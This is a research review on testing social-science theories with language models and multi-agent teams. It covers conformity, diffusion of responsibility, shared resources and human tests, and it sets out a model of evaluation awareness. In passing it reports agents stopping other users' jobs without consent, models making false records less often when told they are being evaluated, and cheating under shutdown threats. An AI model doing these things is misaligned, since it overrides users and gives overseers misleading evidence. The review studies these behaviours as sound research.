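*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether a majority's influence on a model's answer depends on who forms the majority. Twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters first answered multiple-choice questions alone. Each question that a model got right was then asked again in a fresh conversation, after seven scripted participants had all given the same wrong answer. One sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label beside each answer showed that participant's group. The groups were Blue and Green, AI and human, or the model's own family and GPT. The baseline was the same wrong majority without labels.

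| Groups | No labels | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% (n.s.) |
| Own family and GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% (n.s.) | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The percentages show how often a model adopted the wrong answer, and "n.s." marks a rate that did not differ significantly from the baseline. Both average shifts are in the direction Soffer and colleagues expected from Abrams's experiment, although the effect of one's own group is far smaller in models than in people. When the models reasoned before answering, the baseline fell to 6.7% and neither average shift was statistically significant.

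Self-categorization theory was less accurate about allies. It suggests that an ally from one's own group makes dissent easier, but when a majority from the model's own group was wrong, adding such an ally left conformity almost unchanged, at 16.4%. A correct ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. Even without group labels, the smaller models abandoned the wrong answer only when the allies nearly equalled or outnumbered the rest. This looks more like counting votes than like the relief Asch's participants seem to have felt.

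These shifts could reflect something like group loyalty, or a reasonable belief that some sources are more accurate. The design only partly separates these explanations. The labels "Blue" and "Green" give no information about accuracy, yet they produced the largest drop, which is evidence against the second explanation unless the models treat any label in a prompt as relevant. A small Llama model also has little reason to treat other Llama models as more accurate than GPT. With AI and human participants, either explanation is possible.

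Soffer and colleagues also used safety credentials as the labels. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, a wrong majority with the credential raised conformity to 19.6% and one without it lowered conformity to 6.2%, so credibility matters a good deal. But when the prompt said that the model held the credential too, conformity to the credentialed majority rose to 23.5%. Beliefs about accuracy alone would predict a fall, because a model with a credential has more reason to trust its own answer. A more direct test would give each group a track record. If models still followed Blue after seeing that Green was usually right, beliefs about accuracy could not be the reason.

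### Humans as the other group

Social identity theory gives no reason to expect AI agents to be less biased against another group because its members are human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them distribute points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when everyone was an agent, but this bias disappeared when they were told in the prompt that the other group was entirely human.

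Soffer and colleagues likewise found no significant discount for human majorities. Zhong and colleagues had predicted that models would give more weight to advice from humans than from AIs, but the weights were virtually equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses the bias. This explanation is plausible, but they added it to the theory after seeing the result. The allocation task is also hard to interpret if models refuse to do it. In Bose's version, gpt-oss refused more often in some conditions than in others, so the remaining answers were a skewed sample.

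Even without a discount, models do not always listen to people. When a human participant gave the right answer against six AI assistants, the models in Soffer's study sided with the assistants 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven participants were AI assistants that agreed on the wrong answer. This matters wherever a person reviews work alongside several agents and another agent decides whose comments to act on.

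### Who checks the whole system?

Diffusion of responsibility concerns a failure to act, but researchers sometimes use the term for conformity. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), the "bystanders" are simulated auditors who endorse a wrong answer. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was unaffected. Shehata and Li treat diffusion of responsibility and peer pressure as inseparable. They also assume that accuracy falls as social pressure rises, and they measure the pressure by the drop in accuracy, so low accuracy can't be evidence against their account. A test of diffusion of responsibility would vary how many others could act and would not reveal what those others think.

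*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original idea. Claude agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders.

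When teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, wrote programs to detect sepsis, the programs' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent wrote them. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, writing a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't infer a team's safety from how a single agent behaves, or from how a team of the same model behaves on another task.

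Earlier work had found such gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues proposed diffusion of responsibility as the explanation after seeing that a designated safety lead helped, so the theory was at first a label for a known result. They then derived a new prediction from it: teams would be less likely to test the finished program, notice its failures and try to fix them, and these differences would account for the gap. A model judge looked for the three behaviours in the agents' transcripts. Controlling for them reduced the average gap in the sepsis task from 24.1 points to 3.9, so they accounted for 84% of it. In the recommender task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

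The table shows how many points each change added to the safety score of an ordinary team, averaged over five Claude models.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| One agent replaces the team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (n.s.) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (n.s.) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder with authority over the whole program, including the right to change other coders' work, a role similar to criminology's capable guardian. The document was a set of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Teams with this document did not test more often, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious. The group chat helped some models but not others. Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

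Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed in the sepsis task. This fits the theory, since a responsibility that everyone has is still shared. In the recommender task, the safety lead added almost nothing on average. This fits less well, since the safety lead is the remedy aimed most directly at diffusion of responsibility.

The main rival explanation is the division of labour. Darley and Latané's bystanders had no assigned jobs, but each coder was assigned a module to write, and nobody was assigned to test the whole program. An agent that followed its instructions exactly would leave the program untested however many colleagues it had. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within an assignment can be sensible. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep the assignments fixed and vary how many agents are free to run the final test.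 If responsibility diffuses, each agent should become less likely to run the test as that number grows.

The 84% figure also doesn't establish causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed the three behaviours. The model judge also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

### Shared budgets, orders and servers

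In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that many agents took nothing, whereas Hardin's theory would lead us to expect greedy agents. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when one agent coordinated the work for everybody. The teams achieved 7% when their agents couldn't send each other messages.

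As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This looks more like diffusion of responsibility than overuse, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Adding a lead to Claude teams improved results at every size. GPT and Qwen agents, however, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, but the episodes where this happened usually produced more total value.

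A different problem appeared when personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and teams honoured it about half as often as a coordinator did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in context only 47 to 67% of the time. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 45% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them unchanged. Letting only a lead check out gave 47%, little better than rerunning, so appointing a lead does not fix every team problem.

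Paliskara and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts and then tested fixes. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but it doesn't test a theory of the commons, because they derived no predictions from one. The comparison also favours the coordinator, which sees every request and can trade off one user's interests against another's. The budget task is scored by total value, but an agent that represents one researcher has different information and a different job from the coordinator, so part of the gap may come from agents doing what their users asked.

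Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, ran a more controlled test. At its last stage, nine agents each had one job left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so if $m$ agents chose A and $b$ chose B, the number completed was

$$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

Nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents each chose whether to send a request to A or B. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. But the prompt showed every agent that a request to A had just succeeded, and all nine chose A. They completed six jobs, and B received no requests.

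Greed is a poor explanation, because a selfish agent that foresaw the others' choices would have picked B, where it was certain to succeed, over A, where its probability of success was 6/9. Economists know this kind of crowding from the El Farol problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone reasons in the same way from the same information, they all go or all stay home. Copies of one model with identical prompts are an extreme case of this.

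Ezaki and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups completed more jobs when their members had different numbers than when they all had the same number. Individual agents chose each server about as often as before, but they no longer all chose the same server at once.

### A population of 32,000 agents

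In these experiments, the researchers decide which peers an agent meets, but on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents, the agents choose whom to follow. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They looked for two patterns sociologists have found in human networks: homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, and social influence, which makes connected people more alike.

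The order of events helps distinguish homophily from influence. Agents were 1.9 times as likely to follow agents that were already similar to them, which is evidence of homophily. Connected agents then became about six times more similar over a year, which is consistent with influence. The pattern also held for agents that started without a written personality, so matching personalities can't fully explain it.

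By one measure, the agents were more politically polarised than people (0.78, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks). Yet they were less likely to connect along political lines, with a correlation of 0.13 between connected agents' leanings, compared with 0.58 for people. A theory that explains polarisation by people's preference for like-minded company would not predict this combination, and a test with seven scripted peers could not have revealed it.

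Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive, not causal. Connected agents might have become more alike because all agents on the platform were drifting toward one style. The posts became easier for a detector of AI-written text to recognise over the year, which would fit such a drift. An experiment that randomly chose whose posts each agent sees could show whether the connections caused the similarity.

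## When a result carries over from people to models and from tests to use

The experiments on groups of agents assume that a theory about people, such as social identity theory, also applies to language models. They also assume that a model that follows scripted peers in a test will follow real peers in actual use. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A theory might predict a model's answers in an experiment but be little help in predicting how the model treats users. A test that isn't based on a theory about people might still predict that treatment well.

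### Why a theory about people might apply to a model

Models learn from human writing, which is full of people's excuses, bargains and prejudices, so they may pick up some of the patterns that social scientists try to explain. Shah and Varma (2025) give an example from arithmetic in *The potential – and the pitfalls*. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when they are close, like 7 and 8, than when they are far apart, like 2 and 9. Psychologists explain this with a "mental number line". Language models show a similar pattern without special training.

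To make this comparison, researchers need a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which measurement of a model corresponds to which measurement of a person. Here they assumed that people take longer to compare two numbers when the model's internal representations of those numbers are more similar. Shah and Varma warn that many linking hypotheses connect measurements that are only remotely related, which leaves it unclear whether the model explains anything about people. Tests of conformity have the same weakness when researchers treat a sentence promising privacy as equivalent to a closed voting booth.

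A theory should transfer more easily if its mechanism doesn't require a body or emotions. Metacognitive myopia, for example, is the tendency to use the available information competently while neglecting where it came from. Someone who hears the same rumour from five friends may treat it as five pieces of evidence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this idea to attribute biases in models to the information they learned from rather than to hidden faults in their computation. A claim copied across hundreds of websites could mislead a model in much the same way as the rumour misleads a person.

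### Why it might not

Many theories depend on things a model lacks. Children learn through several senses and from far fewer words than a model does. A model playing an unemployed worker has no rent to pay, and a model taking Asch's conformity test has no reputation to protect among the other participants. If a theory's mechanism is fear of poverty or rejection, researchers have to propose a substitute mechanism, such as training that rewarded agreement, before they can derive a prediction for a model.

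Models also vary less than people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as acting like an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose less popular numbers much less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than in people. This low variation is a serious problem for testing theories about how people differ, but a smaller one for testing theories about what most people do.

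Another difficulty is that models' training data probably includes descriptions of the theories and the experiments. Even before language models, developers could beat human intelligence tests by solving the known types of task themselves and writing the solution into a program, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out. Training data can now have a similar effect without anyone intending it. For example, in Bose's version of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B usually conformed when the prompt named the experiment but not when it described a routine task. Wu and colleagues note that a model may infer which events or study a prompt describes, so removing the name isn't always enough.

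The wording of a prompt can also determine whether an effect appears. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models for human cognitive biases and found average susceptibility between 17.8% and 57.3%. More detailed prompts often made the models less susceptible. A researcher who tries only one prompt could therefore accept or reject a theory because of how that prompt was worded.

Finally, the theory may be wrong about people. Sun and colleagues' shopping study left this possibility open because it had no human participants.

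### Changing the experiment

Researchers can check for familiarity by writing new stimuli, changing the numbers or payoffs, or altering a famous experiment so that its usual answer becomes wrong. Ullman did the last when he made the bag of popcorn transparent. Manning and Horton (2026) used new games and altered payoffs in *General Social Agents*, which tests whether a theory can help GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predict what people will do.

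They began with the 11–20 game, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. According to level-k theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player asks for the safe 20, a level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. In the original experiment, 73% of 108 students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Without further instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of plays.

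Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts describing different reasoners, such as one who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4o played the game under each prompt, and they looked for the mixture of prompts that best matched the students' choices:

$$\min_{w}\; d\Big(P,\; \sum_{\theta} w_\theta \hat{P}_\theta\Big), \qquad w_\theta \ge 0,\; \sum_\theta w_\theta = 1$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the students' choices, $\hat{P}_\theta$ is GPT-4o's distribution under prompt $\theta$, $w_\theta$ is that prompt's share of the mixture, and $d$ is a distance measure. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47% of the weight, and one for levels 0 to 5 received 34%.

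For comparison, they fitted three sets of prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning. One set told GPT-4o to be a historical figure, another to have a Myers-Briggs personality type, and the third to always pick a certain number. They then tested every mixture, unchanged, on two of Arad and Rubinstein's variants of the game. In the "costless" variant, any request below 20 pays 17, however low it is. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The share of people asking for 19 was 12% in the original game, 40% in the costless variant and 47% in the cycle variant.

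The table shows the prediction error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, where $Q$ is the predicted distribution. Zero means a perfect match.

| Prompts | Original game (used for fitting) | Costless | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Level-k theory | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | Worse than none | Worse than none |
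| Myers-Briggs types | 2.36 | Worse than none | Worse than none |
| Fixed numbers | 0 | Worse than none | Worse than none |

The fixed-number prompts match the original game perfectly because they copy its results, but they fail once people's choices change. The prompts based on historical figures hardly fit even the original game, and their best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar.

Manning and Horton then wrote four new games, with choices from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, and recruited 955 people to play them. The theory-based prompts reduced the error by 53 to 73% compared with no prompt. In two of the games, they predicted the new players' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's data did. Three of the new games had the same strategic structure as the old ones, but the new players chose differently from the students, so the students' results did not fully carry over to other people.

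For the largest test, a program combined different ranges, bonuses and payoff rules to define 883,320 games, including some that rewarded cooperation. After exclusions, 4,249 people each played one of 1,490 randomly sampled games. The theory-based agents, with the same prompts as before, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as unprompted GPT-4o did. They gave those choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model, a close relative of level-k theory, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. These ratios are geometric averages over games.

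But the agents gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess, which treats every option as equally likely. The uniform guess therefore beat unprompted GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model and the Nash equilibrium, so all three were weak competitors. This test also left out the prompts without theory, so the evidence against them comes from the smaller set of games. Even so, the agents were fitted to 108 students in one game and still beat chance across many unfamiliar games, which is good evidence that the instructions captured something general.

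The result is only indirect evidence about GPT-4o's own conduct. The prompts told it to act as a person with a certain level of reasoning, and its choices in that role predicted people's choices. When it played without those instructions, it nearly always asked for 19. So a developer who wants to know how an assistant will bargain for a user has to test the assistant with the instructions it will have in use. GPT-4o also had nothing to gain from its choices, whereas some human players received the dollar value of their points.

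### Knowing an effect and reproducing it

A model may correctly predict how people behave in a situation and still fail to reproduce that behavior. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao et al., 2026) tested this with eight models on 30 tasks based on classic experiments. In one condition, a model read a description of an experiment and predicted whether a change, such as a new penalty, would raise or lower the outcome. In the other, copies of the model played the participants over several rounds, with and without the change, and Zheng and colleagues measured the change's effect on the group. The score is the share of results in the same direction as the human finding minus the share in the opposite direction.

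The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the right direction 92.0% of the time and the opposite direction 7.3% of the time, for a score of 0.847. In the simulations, the figures were 66.0% and 20.7%, for a score of 0.453. All eight models were worse at reproducing effects than at predicting them, and the lowest simulation score was 0.140.

Zheng and colleagues explain the gap with a framework from the sociologist James Coleman. Social conditions shape what individuals believe and want, those beliefs and wants lead to actions, and the actions combine into an outcome for the group. A model can go wrong at either of the last two steps. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again, and the first player always repeats their first choice. Suppose also that when the second player can see that choice, a person copies it and a model picks the other number. Each player still chooses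 0 half the time, so individual behaviour looks the same for people and models. But seeing the choice raises how often the two players coordinate on the same number from 50% to 100% among people and lowers it to 0% among models.

This example is hypothetical, but the results fit the explanation. Simulations did worse on tasks with more steps between the change and the outcome. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its score only to 0.520, not a statistically significant improvement. Paraphrasing the instruction that set up its role produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593, a wider range than the scores of the eight models.

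The gap may have other causes. The tasks come from classic studies, so a model might predict an effect's direction by remembering the published result. Scoring also considers only an effect's direction, so a tiny difference in the wrong direction counts as a full reversal. The size of the gap varied by subject. In social psychology, the average scores for predicting and reproducing effects were almost equal (0.521 and 0.508), while in the study of networks and communication they were 0.596 and 0.011.

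Manning and Horton's success doesn't contradict this, because they fitted their prompts to human choices and predicted single decisions. Zheng and colleagues did no such fitting, and their agents' mistakes could accumulate. In both studies the models played people, so neither shows directly how an assistant behaves as itself. But Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat a model's ability to describe group failures correctly as evidence that it will avoid them in a team.

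### The dispute over human tests

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop giving models tests designed for people. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot is dead.

A psychological test score may lose its meaning when the test is given to a model, for two reasons. First, psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Without evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the items measure the same thing in both groups, the score may not be comparable. Second, the construct may not suit models. The Big Five summarise differences between people, who have bodies and social lives, and other dimensions might distinguish models better.

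Sühr and colleagues also object that many studies were very unlikely to produce a negative result. In one human sample, average trait scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gives middling answers will look human. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories "subjected to grave danger" by tests they could easily fail. They report that Jung and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2026, giving models human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality and comparing the scores with the models' performance on practical tasks. The questionnaire results did not carry over to the tasks.

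Another concern is anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to things that aren't human. Sühr and colleagues argue that reports of models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases invented by AI. They also worry that companies could avoid liability by presenting their products as independent persons. These risks are real, but the lawyers might have trusted a fluent chatbot even without hearing about exam results.

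Other researchers treat human tests and theories as a starting point. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a validated psychological instrument and finds that models differ in whether they show structured associations. It warns that neutral-looking answers don't prove that a model is unbiased. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* argues that a psychological theory can classify and explain biases and suggest which remedies to try. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, note that many tests of bias in models are adapted from human tests, whose users have already struggled with similar problems.

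The two sides are closer than the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper suggests. They mainly object to treating a model's test score as a measure of a human trait, and they too want tests based on theory. A researcher can use a theory of conformity to predict when a model will follow a majority without claiming that the model wants approval.

Sühr and colleagues list several difficulties with AI-specific tests. It isn't clear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population. A representative sample is hard to define, since one public leaderboard had about 4,500 models but many derived from the same few. New models may also arrive before anyone has finished validating a test on the old ones. Contreras found that a questionnaire designed for models barely predicted how people rated the models' replies, so writing new questions isn't enough. It seems sensible to borrow hypotheses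 from human theories but validate every test again on models.

### From tests to use: EcoLevels

Even a test that measures something real in a model may not predict the model's behaviour in use. Morehouse and colleagues address this problem for social bias, for which researchers have produced many tests, or probes, whose results often conflict. Their framework, EcoLevels, is meant to help researchers choose a probe, reconcile conflicting results and predict where a bias will appear. It considers how closely a probe resembles real use (its ecological validity) and the level at which it looks for bias, such as associations between words or decisions about people.

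For example, a word-association probe might check whether a model pairs "engineer" with men's names more often than with women's. A résumé probe might give the model identical résumés under a man's and a woman's name and ask it to rate each applicant. If the model makes the stereotyped pairing but rates both applicants equally, one researcher could call it biased and another could call it fair.

Morehouse and colleagues use such a conflict to show why both results can be right. The probes test different levels, and an association doesn't always affect a decision. An employer choosing a model to rate applicants should give more weight to the résumé probe because it is closer to the intended use. Equal ratings would do little to reassure someone who wants the model to write children's stories. A better test for that use would be to have the model write stories and count who becomes the engineer.

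The conflict also raises the question of boundary conditions, the circumstances that determine whether an effect appears. One candidate is the amount of information about the applicant. A stereotype may affect the ratings more when the model is given only a name and a job title than when it is given a detailed résumé. Researchers could test this by removing details one at a time and checking whether the ratings begin to follow the word associations. If they do, the association probe would be a useful warning for applications where the model has little information about the person.

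There is evidence that such distinctions matter. In a comparison of nine models, standard benchmarks of gender-occupation bias were no better than chance at identifying the model that would show the least bias in longer texts, and results in different contexts were largely uncorrelated. *BiasLab* (2026), a probe of workplace bias, requires models to answer on a five-point scale of agreement. *BiasLab* acknowledges that this excludes the qualified answers a model might give in practice, and that the relation between probe results and harm in use needs more research.

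EcoLevels doesn't remove the need for that research. Evaluators may disagree about how realistic a probe is, and results from a realistic probe for hiring engineers may not carry over to hiring nurses. The developer of a general-purpose assistant also can't test every use. Quick association probes can still help evaluators decide where to run more realistic ones.

### When a model recognises the test

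A realistic test can mislead if the model realises that it is a test and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action at rate $r_1$ when it recognises a test and $r_0$ when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share $a$ of the tests. The measured rate will be

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

If $r_1$ is 2%, $r_0$ is 10% and $a$ is 75%, the test will show a rate of 4%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in use will be 10%. More tests of the same kind would make the 4% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

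Experiments from 2026 suggest that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Qi and colleagues found that models with tools made fewer false records when a notice told them the task was an evaluation. Ozer and Nti's shutdown threats had no effect on cheating, and they suspected that the models took such explicit threats as a sign of a test. Such cues can also make behaviour worse, since gpt-oss-120B conformed more when the prompt named Asch's experiment.

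None of these results shows how often models recognise tests without being told. A notice shows only how a model behaves when told it is being evaluated, and it may behave differently when it works this out for itself. Researchers could estimate $a$ by asking models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones, though a model that can do this when asked may not think about it otherwise. They could also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this would miss cases where a model recognises a test and doesn't write that down.

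Researchers can check this more directly by comparing a model's behaviour on the test with its behaviour on tasks from real use, taken with users' permission and with private details removed. If the two differ, researchers can add features of the test to the real tasks one by one, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat, until the behaviour changes. The feature that changes it may be a cue that the model is being tested or a genuine boundary condition. To tell these apart, researchers could vary the feature while leaving other signs of a test in place.

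## Training models toward preferences defined by theory

A theory that identifies the best choice in every situation supplies the correct answers, so it can be used to train a model as well as to test one. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with two kinds of agent from economic theory. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose as each agent would in one game, then checked whether the preferences carried over to other games, moral dilemmas and a simulated market.

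### Homo economicus and homo moralis

Homo economicus cares only about its own payoff. Homo moralis also asks what it would get if everyone acted as it does, a question in the spirit of Immanuel Kant's ethics. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, describe its preferences as a mixture of the two concerns, which we can write as

$$u(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against someone who plays $y$. The weight $\kappa$ is 0 for homo economicus and 1 for an agent that considers only the Kantian question.

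In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, a player earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Homo economicus always defects, since defecting yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. For homo moralis, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth $5(1-\kappa) + \kappa = 5 - 4\kappa$, so cooperation is optimal when $\kappa$ is at least 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $3\kappa$ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is optimal when $\kappa$ is at least 1/3.

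An agent with a $\kappa$ of 0.4 would thus cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Homo moralis preferences include no motive to reward kindness or punish its absence. The Kantian term is the same whether the other player cooperates or defects, but defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

Like Fehr and Schmidt's formula for fairness, this one contains only payoffs. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a neutral version of this game and one in which the second option is to "exploit the other person for personal gain". A model with either kind of preference should play both versions the same way.

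Lu and colleagues used a sequential version in which the second player sees the first player's move. A strategy $x$ now has three parts: what to do when moving first, when responding to cooperation, and when responding to defection. Each player is equally likely to move first. Their formula has the same form as the basic one, but it uses expected payoffs and replaces the opponent's actual strategy $y$ with the agent's beliefs about it, $\hat{y}$:

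$$u(x,\hat{y}) = (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid x,\hat{y}] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\pi \mid x,x]$$

They set $\kappa$ to 0.5 for the moral agent and to 0 for the rational one.

### From a formula to 400 examples

The beliefs came from Van Leeuwen and Alger's *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*. Human participants in that study expected others to cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. Lu and colleagues generated games with payoffs between 0 and 100 and found the best strategy for each.

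In one game, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The rational agent defects when moving second, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. When moving first, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.28 if it cooperates and 0.11 if it defects. Its expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. The moral agent also cooperates when moving first, but it answers cooperation with cooperation. Two moral agents would therefore get 81 each, while two rational agents would get 34 and 90, an average of 62.

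Each training example contains a description of the agent's goal, a game, and a worked solution ending in the three choices. Lu and colleagues made 400 examples for each agent and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. For 320 of the 400 examples, they kept only games where the agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as altruists, so that the examples would teach the intended preference.

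Reinforcement learning is an alternative that doesn't need solved games. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on work by Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues, who trained models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a reward that adds a moral judgement of each action to the game's payoff:

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \alpha R_{\text{action}}$$

The newer study uses a model judge to score the quality of the moral reasoning instead of judging actions. Nobody had checked that judge against human moral judgements. Solving the games in advance avoids this problem because the formula determines the answer.

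### Results in three games

Two of the test games did not appear in the training data. In the trust game, the first player may invest money with the second, who can return a fair share or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an even or uneven split. The second player may accept an uneven split or reject it, and rejection leaves both with almost nothing.

The table shows how often each model cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had no extra training.

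| Decision | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trust: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Trust: return a share | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Ultimatum: offer an even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
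| Ultimatum: accept an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

Training clearly changed how the rational agent responded to cooperation in the game it had practised, but the agent did less well in other games. A selfish player should never return money in the trust game, yet the rational agent did so more often than people did. In the ultimatum game, it always rejected 15 points when the alternative was 10.

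The rational agent also always cooperated when moving first in the dilemma, even when defecting had the higher expected payoff according to its own stated beliefs. With one set of payoffs, those beliefs implied an expected 27.5 points from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their selection of training games caused this, because cooperating first was the best choice in many of them. The agent may have learned to cooperate first without learning to calculate whether it should.

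The moral agent's best result came in a game where it answered cooperation with cooperation only 32% of the time. Mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and the cooperator got 10. If one player always exploits the other and chance decides who moves first, each gets 50 on average, more than from mutual cooperation, so the Kantian question favours exploitation here. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) excludes such payoffs from the repeated game by requiring the two unequal payoffs to add up to less than twice the reward for mutual cooperation.

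With a reward of 55, a punishment of 20 and the other payoffs unchanged, the formula still slightly favours answering cooperation with defection (41.4 to 41.0 with the training beliefs), but the moral agent cooperated every time. It also accepted 15 points over 10 in only 2% of ultimatum games, although both homo moralis and homo economicus should accept. These results suggest that the agent learned something about payoffs but did not reliably apply the formula.

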